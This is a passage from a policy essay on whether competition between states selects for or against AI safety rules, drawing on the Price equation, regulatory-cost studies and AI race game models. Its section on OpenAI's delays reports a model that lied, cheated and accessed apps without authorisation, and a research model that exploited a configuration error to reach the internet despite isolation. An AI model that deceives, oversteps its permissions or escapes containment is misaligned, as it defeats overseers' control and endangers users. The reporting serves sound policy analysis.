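In a response to Pinker, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich defends selection between groups as a useful analytical tool. Sexual selection is part of natural selection, but biologists study it separately because the distinction has led to productive research. Henrich argues that separating competition between groups from competition within them has been useful in the same way. The Price equation gives his claim some support, because it can show how much legal enforcement changes the effect of competition between countries, which an ordinary political history could easily miss.

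*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025) summarises a different objection from the philosopher Kim Sterelny. He argues that people usually learn from several others and from their surroundings instead of faithfully copying one person. A custom therefore has no clear parent, and without separate lines of descent it is hard to see how selection could build on earlier successes.

But whole societies can preserve customs for a very long time even if individuals learn in this mixed way. *Cultural Phylogenetics of the Tupi Language Family in Lowland South America* used family trees of languages to estimate how often customs changed. Across 48 traits from Austronesian, Bantu and Indo-European societies, it reports a median of 2.9 changes per 10,000 years. Among Tupi speakers, shamanism, warfare and beliefs about paternity changed about once per 10,000 years. Laws should be easier to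 trace than these customs because governments write them down, although a single statute may combine ideas from several countries.

Pinker's argument works well against the claim that states evolve just as organisms do. It is less effective against the narrower claim that a rule has become more common because it helped the countries that had it. That claim is about cause and effect, and its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone calls the process Darwinian.

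### How fast selection could change AI rules

Even if selection between states is real, it may be too slow to matter for AI. The best numbers come from the 1995 study of New Guinea by Soltis, Boyd and Richerson. Turchin reports in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that between 1.6 and 31.3 per cent of clans died out in each 25-year generation, depending on the ethnic group, with a median of 16.7 per cent.

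A simple calculation shows why a custom would need centuries to spread this way. Suppose that only clans without the custom die out, and that the surviving clans fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. If e is the share of clans without the custom that die out in each generation, the ratio of clans with it to clans without it is multiplied every generation by

1 / (1 − e)

For the custom to spread from 1 per cent of clans to 90 per cent, this ratio has to rise 891-fold, from 1/99 to 9. The table shows how long that would take at the New Guinea rates.

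| Share of clans dying out per generation | Generations needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 per cent (lowest) | 421 | about 10,500 |
| 16.7 per cent (median) | 37 | about 930 |
| 18 per cent (the Mae Enga) | 34 | about 860 |
| 31.3 per cent (highest) | 18 | about 450 |

The median and the highest rate give times close to the 500 to 1,000 years that Soltis and colleagues estimated. The calculation favors selection because it assumes that every clan that died out did so because it lacked the custom. A clan might instead have lost a war because it had fewer men or worse luck. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich also admit that the New Guinea records contain little information about which customs helped clans survive.

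States would probably change even more slowly than this. Turchin points out that clans died out often but whole language groups very rarely, which is why New Guinea still has more than 1,000 languages. Most of the fighting was between clans that shared a language and much of their culture. A modern country is more like a language group than a clan. Even if countries disappeared at the median rate for clans, a set of five AI powers would lose a member only about once every 27 years.

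AI changes much faster. METR, an evaluation organisation, has found that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's tasks mostly involve software. At this rate, time horizons would double about 83 times in one New Guinea generation. The trend probably won't last that long, but extinction is still too slow to matter for AI policy over the next few years.

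Differences in economic growth also act slowly. If one economy grows by 4 per cent a year and another by 2 per cent, the first needs about 36 years to double in size relative to the second. Computing power can shift faster. If one country doubles its computing power every year while another increases its own by half, the ratio between them doubles in about two and a half years. Differential growth could therefore matter within a few years if success means control of computing power, but hardly at all over that period if it means national wealth.

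Selective migration can be faster still. Chinese companies expanded their training in Southeast Asia within months of the American restriction on the H20 chip, although they were seeking chips, not lighter safety rules. Selective imitation usually takes longer because governments have to draft and pass laws. India passed its data protection act in 2023, five years after the European law that influenced it took effect. *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* shows that imitation can work quickly, but its model does not include legislative delays.

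Migration and imitation are therefore the two processes most likely to affect AI rules soon, but even they may be too slow. If a government takes three years to copy a law, time horizons will have doubled ten times at METR's rate, making them about 1,000 times longer. The law may suit the new models badly even if it worked well for those that existed when another country passed it. Selection might then favour governments that can revise their rules quickly more than it favours particular technical rules, though nobody has tested this.

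### What an evolutionary account must predict

An account based on interests and bargaining already predicts that a government will change its AI rules when they become more burdensome for voters or companies, when a different party wins power, or when a stronger country demands it. Convergence is poor evidence for selection, because similar lobbying in each country could also lead several governments to loosen their rules at once.

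*Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* notes that direct evidence of cultural transmission is rare outside the laboratory, but that a record of which groups adopted a practice can be a good substitute. For AI, this would mean recording when each government adopted a particular rule, which countries already had it, and how those countries were doing at the time.

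Such a record could show that governments copy successful countries, but a harmful rule can spread in the same way. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* compares cultural transmission to a virus, because a practice can spread without benefiting the people who adopt it. Researchers would therefore also need evidence of how the rule affected the countries that had it.

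Suppose two countries have equally large markets, equal bargaining power and different rules for testing AI models. One country's rule prevents expensive failures, and its AI industry then grows faster. If selection is at work, this success should make the rule more common, either because other governments adopt it or because more of the world's AI development takes place under it. This should happen even if lobbying, outside pressure and the other governments' interests stay the same. If only interests and bargaining mattered, there would be no reason to expect other governments to adopt the rule in those circumstances.

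## Whether AI safety rules weaken a country against its rivals

Competition between countries selects against AI safety rules only if those rules make a country weaker. If success means national strength, β_g in the Price equation is the effect of a rule on that strength. If a testing rule barely changes national strength, β_g is close to zero, and competition hardly affects how common the rule is, even if countries' testing rules differ widely. If the rule makes a country stronger, β_g is positive and competition helps the rule spread.

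People who think that rivalry rewards power over safety usually assume that safety rules weaken a country substantially. Those who expect governments to copy good rules assume that the effect is small, or that careful countries do better in the end. Complaints from companies don't show which view is right, because a rule can burden developers without weakening the country. A fine, for example, moves money from a company to the treasury.

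### What rules could cost

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri collects statements from American politicians and companies that see regulation as a handicap. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the United States would beat China by innovating faster, not by burdening its developers with European-style rules. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. OpenAI told the American government that state AI laws could hurt the economy and undermine national security. OpenAI had an interest in saying this because it would have had to comply with those laws, but it may still have been right.

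Compliance takes money, staff and computing power away from research, although the estimated costs of the EU AI Act are small for a leading developer.

Delay could set the leaders back more. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons roughly triple in half a year. If a country held back every new model for six months, the models it used could handle tasks only about a third as long as its rivals' could.

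Talented people and investors might also leave. In a survey by Tech Nation, a British start-up network, 43 per cent of founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters out of the country. But Tech Nation also complained about shortages of AI talent and of capital for growing companies, so founders may have reasons to leave other than safety rules, and those who consider moving may not do so.

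The long-run effect depends on whether a rule delays releases or slows research. Suppose developers must test each model for six months before release but can work on the next one in the meantime. The country's public models then stay six months behind. If the rule instead ties up so many people and chips that research runs 10 per cent slower, the country is six months behind after five years and a year behind after ten.

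### The assumptions behind trading regulation for speed

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of giving up oversight to win the AI race. Its supporters believe that the national security benefit of each extra month of speed outweighs the risks that oversight would remove. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if three assumptions are true, and disputes all three.

The durable lead assumption is that a burst of unregulated speed can produce a long-lasting lead. Abiri's main evidence against it comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China at the time, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion of private AI investment against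 China's $9.3 billion. Methods still spread through published research, openly released models and researchers who changed jobs. OpenAI itself wrote in 2026 that advanced AI capabilities "tend to diffuse quickly".

Some of Abiri's figures overstate how far China caught up. The gap between American and Chinese models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024, but by then the best models scored so close to the maximum that the exam could hardly measure the differences between them. As of late 2026, the best downloadable Chinese models are still some months behind the strongest American ones.

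A short lead is also easy to lose, since a three-month delay erases a three-month lead. Abiri's argument therefore depends on such a lead being worth little because the rival will soon have the same capabilities. That is plausible unless a few months are enough to do something irreversible. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has argued that the first country to lead in AI gains advantages that compound. This could happen, for example, if the leading country uses its AI to speed up its AI research. Data from 2024 cannot rule this out, because AI did much less of the research then.

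Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* defended regulation in 2023 for nearly the opposite reason. It argued that the United States was so far ahead of China that it could accept safety rules even if they slowed innovation. As the gap closed, this argument grew weaker and Abiri's grew stronger.

The second assumption is that rules slow AI development enough to matter. Abiri calls this the low drag assumption, which is confusing because people who hold it think regulation causes a lot of drag.

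Much of Abiri's evidence compares good regulation with bad regulation rather than with no regulation. Britain's financial regulator runs a sandbox that cut average authorisation time for companies by 40 per cent compared with its usual procedure. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let the regulator charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. These examples show that a well-staffed regulator can work much faster than a poorly staffed one, but a company that needed no approval would not have to wait at all.

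Other evidence does not directly address whether AI safety rules weaken a country. IBM cut the time it needed to clear data for use by about 60 per cent after adopting common standards for recording where the data came from, but it adopted them voluntarily. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57 per cent of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies. In a model by Chan, Papyshev and Yarime, minimal AI regulation never maximises consumer welfare, but consumer welfare is not the same as national strength.

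Abiri considers environmental regulation perhaps the strongest evidence. The economist Michael Porter argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules can push companies to innovate. Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, distinguish three versions of this idea. Rules may change the direction of innovation, cause some innovation that would not otherwise have happened, or make companies and even whole economies more productive. The first two versions have reasonable support, but the third, which matters most for national strength, is more controversial.

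Meyers and de Streel, whose project had support from Amazon, Microsoft and several regulators, add that rules encourage innovation only if companies have a realistic alternative. A car maker can replace petrol engines with batteries, but a rule that limited the training of powerful models might leave developers with nothing comparable to build.

Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can be expensive. By one estimate, the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. The evidence supports Abiri's claim that a rule's cost depends heavily on its design, but it does not show that a well-designed AI safety rule costs almost nothing.

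The third assumption, net strategic benefit, is that being first adds more to a country's security than rushed and lightly regulated AI takes away. Some of the dangers Abiri describes, such as easier access to biological weapons, would threaten every country, but rushing can also weaken the specific country that does it. Navigating AI Risks gives the example of Japan's nuclear industry, where poor enforcement of safety rules helped turn the 2011 tsunami into a disaster at the Fukushima plant. Nuclear power supplied about 30 per cent of Japan's electricity before the accident and none in 2014.

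A safety rule adds to a country's strength overall if

p × L > c

where p is the amount by which the rule reduces the chance of a serious accident, L is the strength the country would lose in one, and c is the strength it gives up by having the rule. If an accident would cost a country two years of progress and a rule makes one 10 percentage points less likely, the rule is worth a delay of up to 2.4 months. Nobody has reliable values of p or L for AI, which is one reason why people who agree about the cost of a rule can still disagree about whether it weakens a country.

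### Why Europe fell behind

Critics of regulation often point to Europe, which has strict digital laws and few leading technology companies. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* reports that Vance told the EU it was "late to the race" in AI because its rules had held back technological progress.

Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, blames Europe's lag in technology on causes other than digital regulation. Europe's capital markets are fragmented and shallow, so a start-up that needs hundreds of millions of euros may have to raise the money in the United States. Harsh bankruptcy laws discourage people from founding risky companies, and inflexible labour markets make it expensive to close a project that fails. Restrictive immigration policy keeps out skilled people. The timing partly supports her argument. Amazon, Google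 and Facebook were already giants when the GDPR took effect in 2018, although Europe had had a data protection law since the 1990s.

Bradford shows that regulation was probably not the main cause of the gap, but it could still have widened it. Jia, Jin and Wagman found that venture investment in European technology companies fell, relative to investment in American ones, after the GDPR took effect. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel estimated that the law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Research by Blind, Niebel and Rammer, which Meyers and de Streel cite, suggests that companies moved from radical innovation towards small improvements.

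These effects seem large, but it is hard to tell how much they affect national strength. A country loses little if an app disappears because it could not handle personal data lawfully. The GDPR also affected many small companies, while a safety rule for the most powerful AI models would apply to a handful of very rich ones.

European rules have sometimes helped European companies. When the EU made the GSM standard for mobile phones compulsory, Nokia and Ericsson, which had helped to develop it, became world leaders in network equipment. Lawmakers hoped the GDPR would create a thriving European privacy technology industry, but Meyers and de Streel report that it did not. They conclude that strict rules have helped European industry in fields where it already had an advantage, such as chemicals. The same AI safety rule could therefore strengthen a country whose developers are good at testing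 and weaken one whose developers are not, and rivalry would then push the first country towards the rule and the second away from it.

### The delays OpenAI chose

OpenAI's recent decisions give unusually direct evidence of how much safeguards can slow a leading developer. In July 2026 an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain OpenAI's most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, its next model, and would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready.

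According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total.

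According to OpenAI, its monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference (the running of models) that it checks. If a developer's computing power doubles every year, a 20 per cent overhead sets the developer back by about three months of growth. The real setback is smaller because the overhead applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, says the new version was expected to be much better at working without human help. OpenAI shelved it after internal tests. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence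 in finishing tasks against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI said in November that requiring stronger evidence of safety slows its releases but gives it more confidence to proceed.

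OpenAI's safeguards therefore had a real downside, though probably a small one for the United States. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers waited only a few weeks longer than planned for a better model. In the meantime they could use models from other American developers. Holding back the earlier model may even have made the country stronger, because an agent that exceeds its instructions is dangerous to the army or bank that uses it.

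OpenAI has more to fear from its competitors than the United States has from its rivals. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. Fortune (2025) had already reported a clause in OpenAI's safety framework under which the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A law that bound every American developer would remove OpenAI's disadvantage against domestic competitors. It might also add little to OpenAI's own costs, since OpenAI (2026) said in May that some of its internal practices already went further than the law required.

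Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer because of security concerns. Tech Brew contrasted this with the hands-off approach of Trump's first months back in office. Officials who wanted to beat China still slowed a leading American developer when they thought unrestricted access was a security risk. This is some evidence against the view that rivalry always rewards speed, and it fits the bellicist prediction that rules survive if they add to a country's power.

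### China as a test

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. Providers have to register their algorithms, pass a security assessment and keep their output in line with "core socialist values". Under these rules China has caught up, and its developers now make the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It should have fallen further behind if rules of this kind were crippling.

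Approval also became faster. Baidu's ERNIE Bot waited roughly six months, but Abiri reports that most leading Chinese language models later passed within weeks, after regulators standardised the paperwork. Eleven companies had approval within a month of the rules taking effect, and by March 2025 the government had registered 346 services.

But China's rules are lighter than this description suggests. They cover only services offered to the public, so a developer can train a model and use it internally without approval. The government also dropped two demanding parts of its draft, a general licensing requirement and a clause on the accuracy of output. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China regulates AI leniently for strategic reasons and that this may give its companies a short-term advantage. Chinese officials, too, may therefore have believed that heavier rules would weaken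 the country.

American chip controls make it hard to isolate the effect of Chinese rules. A Chinese developer that is several months behind may be short of chips, held up by regulators, or both. The controls may also have encouraged developers to use their chips more efficiently. DeepSeek reportedly trained a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 for $6 million on restricted chips, although the full cost of developing it was probably much higher.

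State support can hide how much safety rules slow a country's developers. China's 2017 plan aimed to make the country the world's major centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Navigating AI Risks notes that the government dedicated huge sums to it. If subsidies speed up a country's developers by six months and rules slow them by three, an observer sees only a gain of three months and may conclude that the rules caused no delay. Chip shortages can make the rules look more harmful than they are. Nobody knows whether these two errors cancel out. Chinese developers have also mostly been catching up, which is easier than being the first to find new methods.

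Researchers could learn more by comparing Chinese developers that serve the public with similar ones that sell only to businesses, since both face the same chip controls but only the first group needs approval. For now, China is good evidence that a country can have binding rules on AI and stay close to the lead. The Chinese case is of little use for judging how much safety testing would weaken a country, because Chinese regulators mainly check models' output on politics and society, not whether the models could help someone build a weapon.

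### Which rules are likely to cost the most

The effect on national strength probably differs a great deal between kinds of rule.

| Kind of rule | How it could weaken a country | How it could strengthen a country | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | New models arrive later | Faults come to light before armies and companies depend on a model | Delays of weeks to months at OpenAI and Baidu, but no estimate of the effect on national strength |
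| Liability for harm | Developers avoid useful but risky products | Developers invest in preventing accidents | Mostly comparisons with other industries |
| Data protection | Developers have less data, and fewer start-ups find investors | People trust AI products more | Measured losses of investment and apps under the GDPR, but not specific to AI |
| Security of model weights | Researchers work more slowly and security costs money | Rivals find it harder to steal models | Known leaks and thefts, but no good estimate of the cost |

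Testing should slow developers only a little if it is short and they can keep working on their next model. It slows them a lot when it stops training, as at OpenAI, or when regulators have too few staff to keep up.

There is no good evidence on whether liability for AI strengthens or weakens a country, and comparisons with other industries support both views. In 1974 Congress limited how much American cardholders could lose to fraud. Payment companies then had to bear the losses, and they developed systems for detecting suspicious purchases that were among the first commercial uses of neural networks. By contrast, a 1996 law gave American websites immunity for what their users posted, and many people credit it with helping American internet companies grow.

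Data protection is the most likely of the four to weaken a country, since it can restrict the data that developers train on and does little to make the country more powerful. But Bradford's analysis suggests that this effect is small compared with those of shallow capital markets or restrictive immigration policy.

Securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the clearest strategic benefit. Anyone who copies the weights gets the result of an expensive training run for almost nothing. The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, and other developers soon built many new models from them. But a law requiring developers to keep their weights secret would end open release, which Chinese developers have used to win users around the world. Such a law would help a country that leads with closed models and could harm one that competes by giving its models away.

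## Whether safety practices can spread among rivals when AI harms cross borders

The damage from a careless AI policy may stay within the country or spread abroad. A faulty medical system harms patients in the country that approved it. A model that helps somebody make a dangerous virus harms people everywhere, including in countries that tested their models thoroughly. Careless countries can fall behind their rivals when the harm is domestic, but careful countries gain no competitive advantage when everyone suffers equally.

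### Why harm to everyone does not hold back a careless country

Suppose Northland tests its AI models strictly and Southland does not. Southland gains g from the extra speed and can expect to lose L in accidents that affect only its own people. Its carelessness also costs each country, including Southland itself, a further loss of D. Compared with a world in which both countries are careful, Southland's result is g − L − D and Northland's is −D. Southland's advantage over Northland is therefore

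(g − L − D) − (−D) = g − L

D cancels out of the comparison because both countries lose the same amount from it. If g is 6 points, L is 2 and D is 10, Southland's carelessness leaves it 6 points worse off and Northland 10 points worse off, so Southland gains 4 points on its rival. It would gain the same 4 points if D were 100. But if L rose to 8, Southland would fall 2 points behind.

All three processes of cultural group selection depend on comparisons like this one. A government looking for a country to copy sees that Southland is ahead, and a company choosing where to settle would face D in either country. In the Price equation, D lowers every country's success by the same amount, so it leaves β_g unchanged.

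Governments that look ahead can still respond to D, because they compare their own options instead of comparing countries. Southland gets 0 if it is careful and g − L − D if it is not, so it does better by being careful whenever g is less than L + D. That calculation leaves out the harm to Northland. For the two countries together, Southland's carelessness is worthwhile only if g is more than L + 2D. The table shows the results when L is 2 and D is 10.

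| Southland's gain from speed | Comparison between countries favours | Southland's own interest favours | The countries' joint interest favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Care | Care | Care |
| 2 to 12 | Carelessness | Care | Care |
| 12 to 22 | Carelessness | Carelessness | Care |
| More than 22 | Carelessness | Carelessness | Carelessness |

When the gain is between 2 and 12, selection would spread carelessness, but a far-sighted government would avoid it without a treaty. Between 12 and 22, the two countries need an agreement to avoid it.

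A government that cares only about its country's rank, and not about how well the country does, will ignore D however far ahead it looks. D cancels out only if both countries are equally exposed to it. If better hospitals and stronger computer security reduced Northland's loss from 10 to 7, Southland's advantage would shrink from 4 points to 1. Careful countries can therefore improve their position by preparing for other countries' accidents.

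### A race between two developers

The example omits any special prize for finishing first. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied a race with such a prize in *To regulate or not*. In its simplest version, two developers work through a fixed number of steps. The first to finish wins a large prize, which they split if they tie. An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one and avoids the cost of precautions, but with probability p_r, a setback wipes out its earnings. Developers tend to copy others who earn more.

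If the prize is large and close, it outweighs everything else, and a short calculation gives the main results. Count the prize as 1 for each unit of time that a safe developer needs to win it. Two safe developers can then each expect 1/2. Two unsafe developers finish s times sooner but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p_r, so each can expect s(1 − p_r)/2. Both do better with safe development if

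p_r > 1 − 1/s

But when an unsafe developer races a safe one, it takes the whole prize, worth s(1 − p_r), and the safe one gets nothing. If a developer is equally likely to meet either type, a safe one earns 1/4 on average and an unsafe one earns 3s(1 − p_r)/4. Imitation therefore favours safety only if

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, because developers would all do better if everyone worked safely, but those who copy successful rivals end up working unsafely. Above 78 per cent, the danger is high enough for safe development to spread without regulation. Below 33 per cent, unsafe development spreads and also gives developers the highest average earnings, so Han and colleagues warn that regulation could do harm at that level of danger.

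The results change when the prize is far away and developers care more about what they earn at each step. With a 60 per cent risk of a setback, unsafe developers took over in a short race. In a long race, safe developers took over, along with those who were safe as long as their rivals were. Believing that a decisive breakthrough is near can therefore make safety harder to sustain, even if the belief is wrong.

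Han and colleagues found the same thresholds when a setback also harmed the other developers in the race. However, they measured social welfare by the developers' average earnings. The model leaves out bystanders, so the 33 per cent threshold allows too much risk if an accident would also harm the public. It also leaves out states. Each developer could be treated as a country, but a real country has several developers, as well as voters and regulators who may disagree with them.

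### Regulators who gain nothing by enforcing rules

Alalawi and colleagues include regulators in their game and ask whether enforcement pays. A regulator that enforces its rules spends c_R on doing so, and a further v when it punishes an unsafe developer whose product people use. In the basic version, users cannot tell whether the regulator does its job, so the funding it receives when they adopt AI is the same either way and cancels out of the comparison just as D did. If x is the share of users who trust AI and y is the share of developers who comply, the payoff from enforcing minus the payoff from not enforcing is

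−c_R − x(1 − y)v

A regulator that enforces the rules always earns less than one that does nothing. The gap is 0.7 if c_R and v are both 0.5, 80 per cent of users trust AI, and half the developers comply. Regulators who copy colleagues who earn more therefore stop enforcing, and developers then stop complying. Heavier fines do not help, because regulators who have stopped enforcing do not impose them.

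Governments could reward regulators for catching unsafe developers, but as compliance spreads, regulators have nobody left to catch and the reward disappears. Regulators then relax and unsafe developers return. In some of the simulations, this cycle repeated indefinitely.

A better solution is for users to adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that does not enforce its rules then loses its funding, which Alalawi and colleagues set at 4. Once every developer complies, enforcement is worthwhile if

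4x > c_R

where x is now the share of users who trust AI on this condition. If enforcement costs 0.5, more than one user in eight is enough to make it pay. If it costs 5, it does not pay even when every user is this discerning. The simulations followed the same pattern. Cheap enforcement could lead to full trust and safe development. When enforcement was expensive, discerning users were not enough to make development safe, and sometimes they only reduced the use of AI. Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend that governments build up their own capacity to assess AI and subsidise organisations that make regulation more effective.

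Discerning users punish a regulator that fails to protect them. But people in Southland have little reason to give up a fast and useful model because it endangers Northland. Trust from discerning users can therefore sustain rules against harm at home more easily than rules against harm abroad. The game has only one jurisdiction, so it cannot test this, and competition between islands of regulation remains a proposal.

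### What boundaries between groups change

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, model cultural group selection among groups of people who use AI, not among states. In their model, people who let AI do most of their work learn more accurately at first, but their results are so alike that the group makes fewer discoveries for others to build on. Variety is preserved when people ask AI for suggestions and do the work themselves, though they improve more slowly. In one comparison, a population that started using AI for suggestions took 18 rounds of learning to overtake one that started letting AI do the work.

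Zhong and colleagues then divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups. When people could copy the habits of anyone in the population, letting AI do the work became dominant in all three groups. When they looked within their own group 85 per cent of the time, using AI only for suggestions spread to all three groups. That result came from a single run, and across a larger set of runs, using AI only for suggestions spread only if people looked within their own group more than about 90 per cent of the time.

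A boundary between groups gives a group time to benefit from a practice before one with quicker rewards replaces it. A country whose safety tests bring benefits only after several years may need similar protection, which it could get, for instance, by applying its rules to every model sold there.

In Zhong and colleagues' model, people learn skills only from their own group, so the benefit stays within that group. If a careless group could damage its neighbours' skills, restricting copying between groups would not protect those neighbours. The model therefore supports the case for protecting safety norms that mainly benefit the country that has them, but it does not address harm that crosses borders. They acknowledge that it has little empirical validation.

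### How people behaved in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play an AI race game for money. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person acted as a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round.

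A safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Each player earned 1 point if both chose safe and 2 points if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and if they tied, each got 50.

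Only players who won or tied risked a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the race. A player who had always chosen unsafe faced the treatment's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, and one who had chosen unsafe half the time faced half that.

The last column of the table shows how many points each player could expect if both always chose unsafe, calculated from the experiment's payoffs. If both always chose safe, each could expect 59 points in every treatment.

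| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices | Expected points if both are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 97 | 64.0 per cent | 61.2 |
| 60 per cent | 105 | 55.8 per cent | 27.2 |
| 90 per cent | 136 | 56.4 per cent | 6.8 |

At the highest risk, 90 per cent, people still chose unsafe development more than half the time, although a pair that stayed safe had an expected payoff more than eight times that of a pair that never did. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but they found practically no difference (a standardised effect of −0.03). People's general willingness to gamble did not predict their choices either. Unsafe choices were more common in the 10 per cent treatment, which the researchers added later, but the standardised differences from the other two treatments were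 fairly small (0.34 and 0.32) and only just reached statistical significance.

In analyses the researchers had not planned, people who had just chosen safe had about 1.9 times the odds of switching to unsafe if their rival had just chosen unsafe. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. A second regression accounted for this by giving each pair its own baseline, which reduced the figure to about 1.3 times, and that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

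The evidence about falling behind is weaker still, so the paper's title overstates its evidence. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this effect was statistically significant only if the regression included the player's first choice in the game. For people who had just chosen unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly negative.

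Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. The setbacks also harmed only the player who suffered them. If governments match a rival's carelessness, it could spread before anyone knows whether it helped. They would be reacting to what the rival did rather than how well it was doing, so this would not be selective imitation.

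### When two self-interested states would both pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents the only formal model discussed here whose players are states. Two states compete to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically important field. Each chooses to race or to pause. A state that pauses keeps working, but with maximum safety, so it may still eventually win. Racing is faster, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of the system and both states suffer a catastrophe.

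A safe win is worth 1 to a state. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, so W measures how much better it is to win than to lose. A catastrophe costs C, which can be greater than 1. If the rival is pausing, a state should pause too when

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × q − 1

Here s is the chance that a state keeps control if it races and wins, set at 0.85, σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both states choose the same policy. The larger the advantage of winning, or the stronger the rival, the worse a catastrophe must be before a state prefers to pause.

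C must be higher before a state should pause even if its rival races. The table gives both thresholds for two equally capable states, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Advantage of winning and technical uncertainty | C at which a joint pause becomes stable | C at which a state should pause whatever its rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
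| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times the value of winning. If it is more than 8.9 times that value, both pause without needing to trust each other. In between, each state wants to do what the other does, so whether they race or pause depends on whether they trust each other.

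A large gap between the states creates a different problem, because the leader can be willing to pause when its rival is not. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the leading state would win 88 per cent of the time if both chose the same policy. The leader should then pause whenever C is above about 1.4, whatever its rival does. But the trailing state can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses, so it will join the pause only if C is at least 3.6. If C is 2.5, for example, the leader pauses and its rival races.

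These states respond to shared harm because each compares its own prospects under two policies. If each cared only about how its results compared with its rivals', C would cancel out, as D did. The argument for a moratorium therefore depends on governments fearing disaster for their own countries as well as wanting to stay ahead.

Whether safety practices spread also depends on both governments seeing the danger the same way. Roussel and colleagues treat C as known but acknowledge that leaders may disagree about it. They believe concern is rising, citing opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that more people worry about AI, but not that leaders think a catastrophe would be 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. The 15 per cent risk is also an assumption, based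 on surveys of experts who disagree widely. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe.

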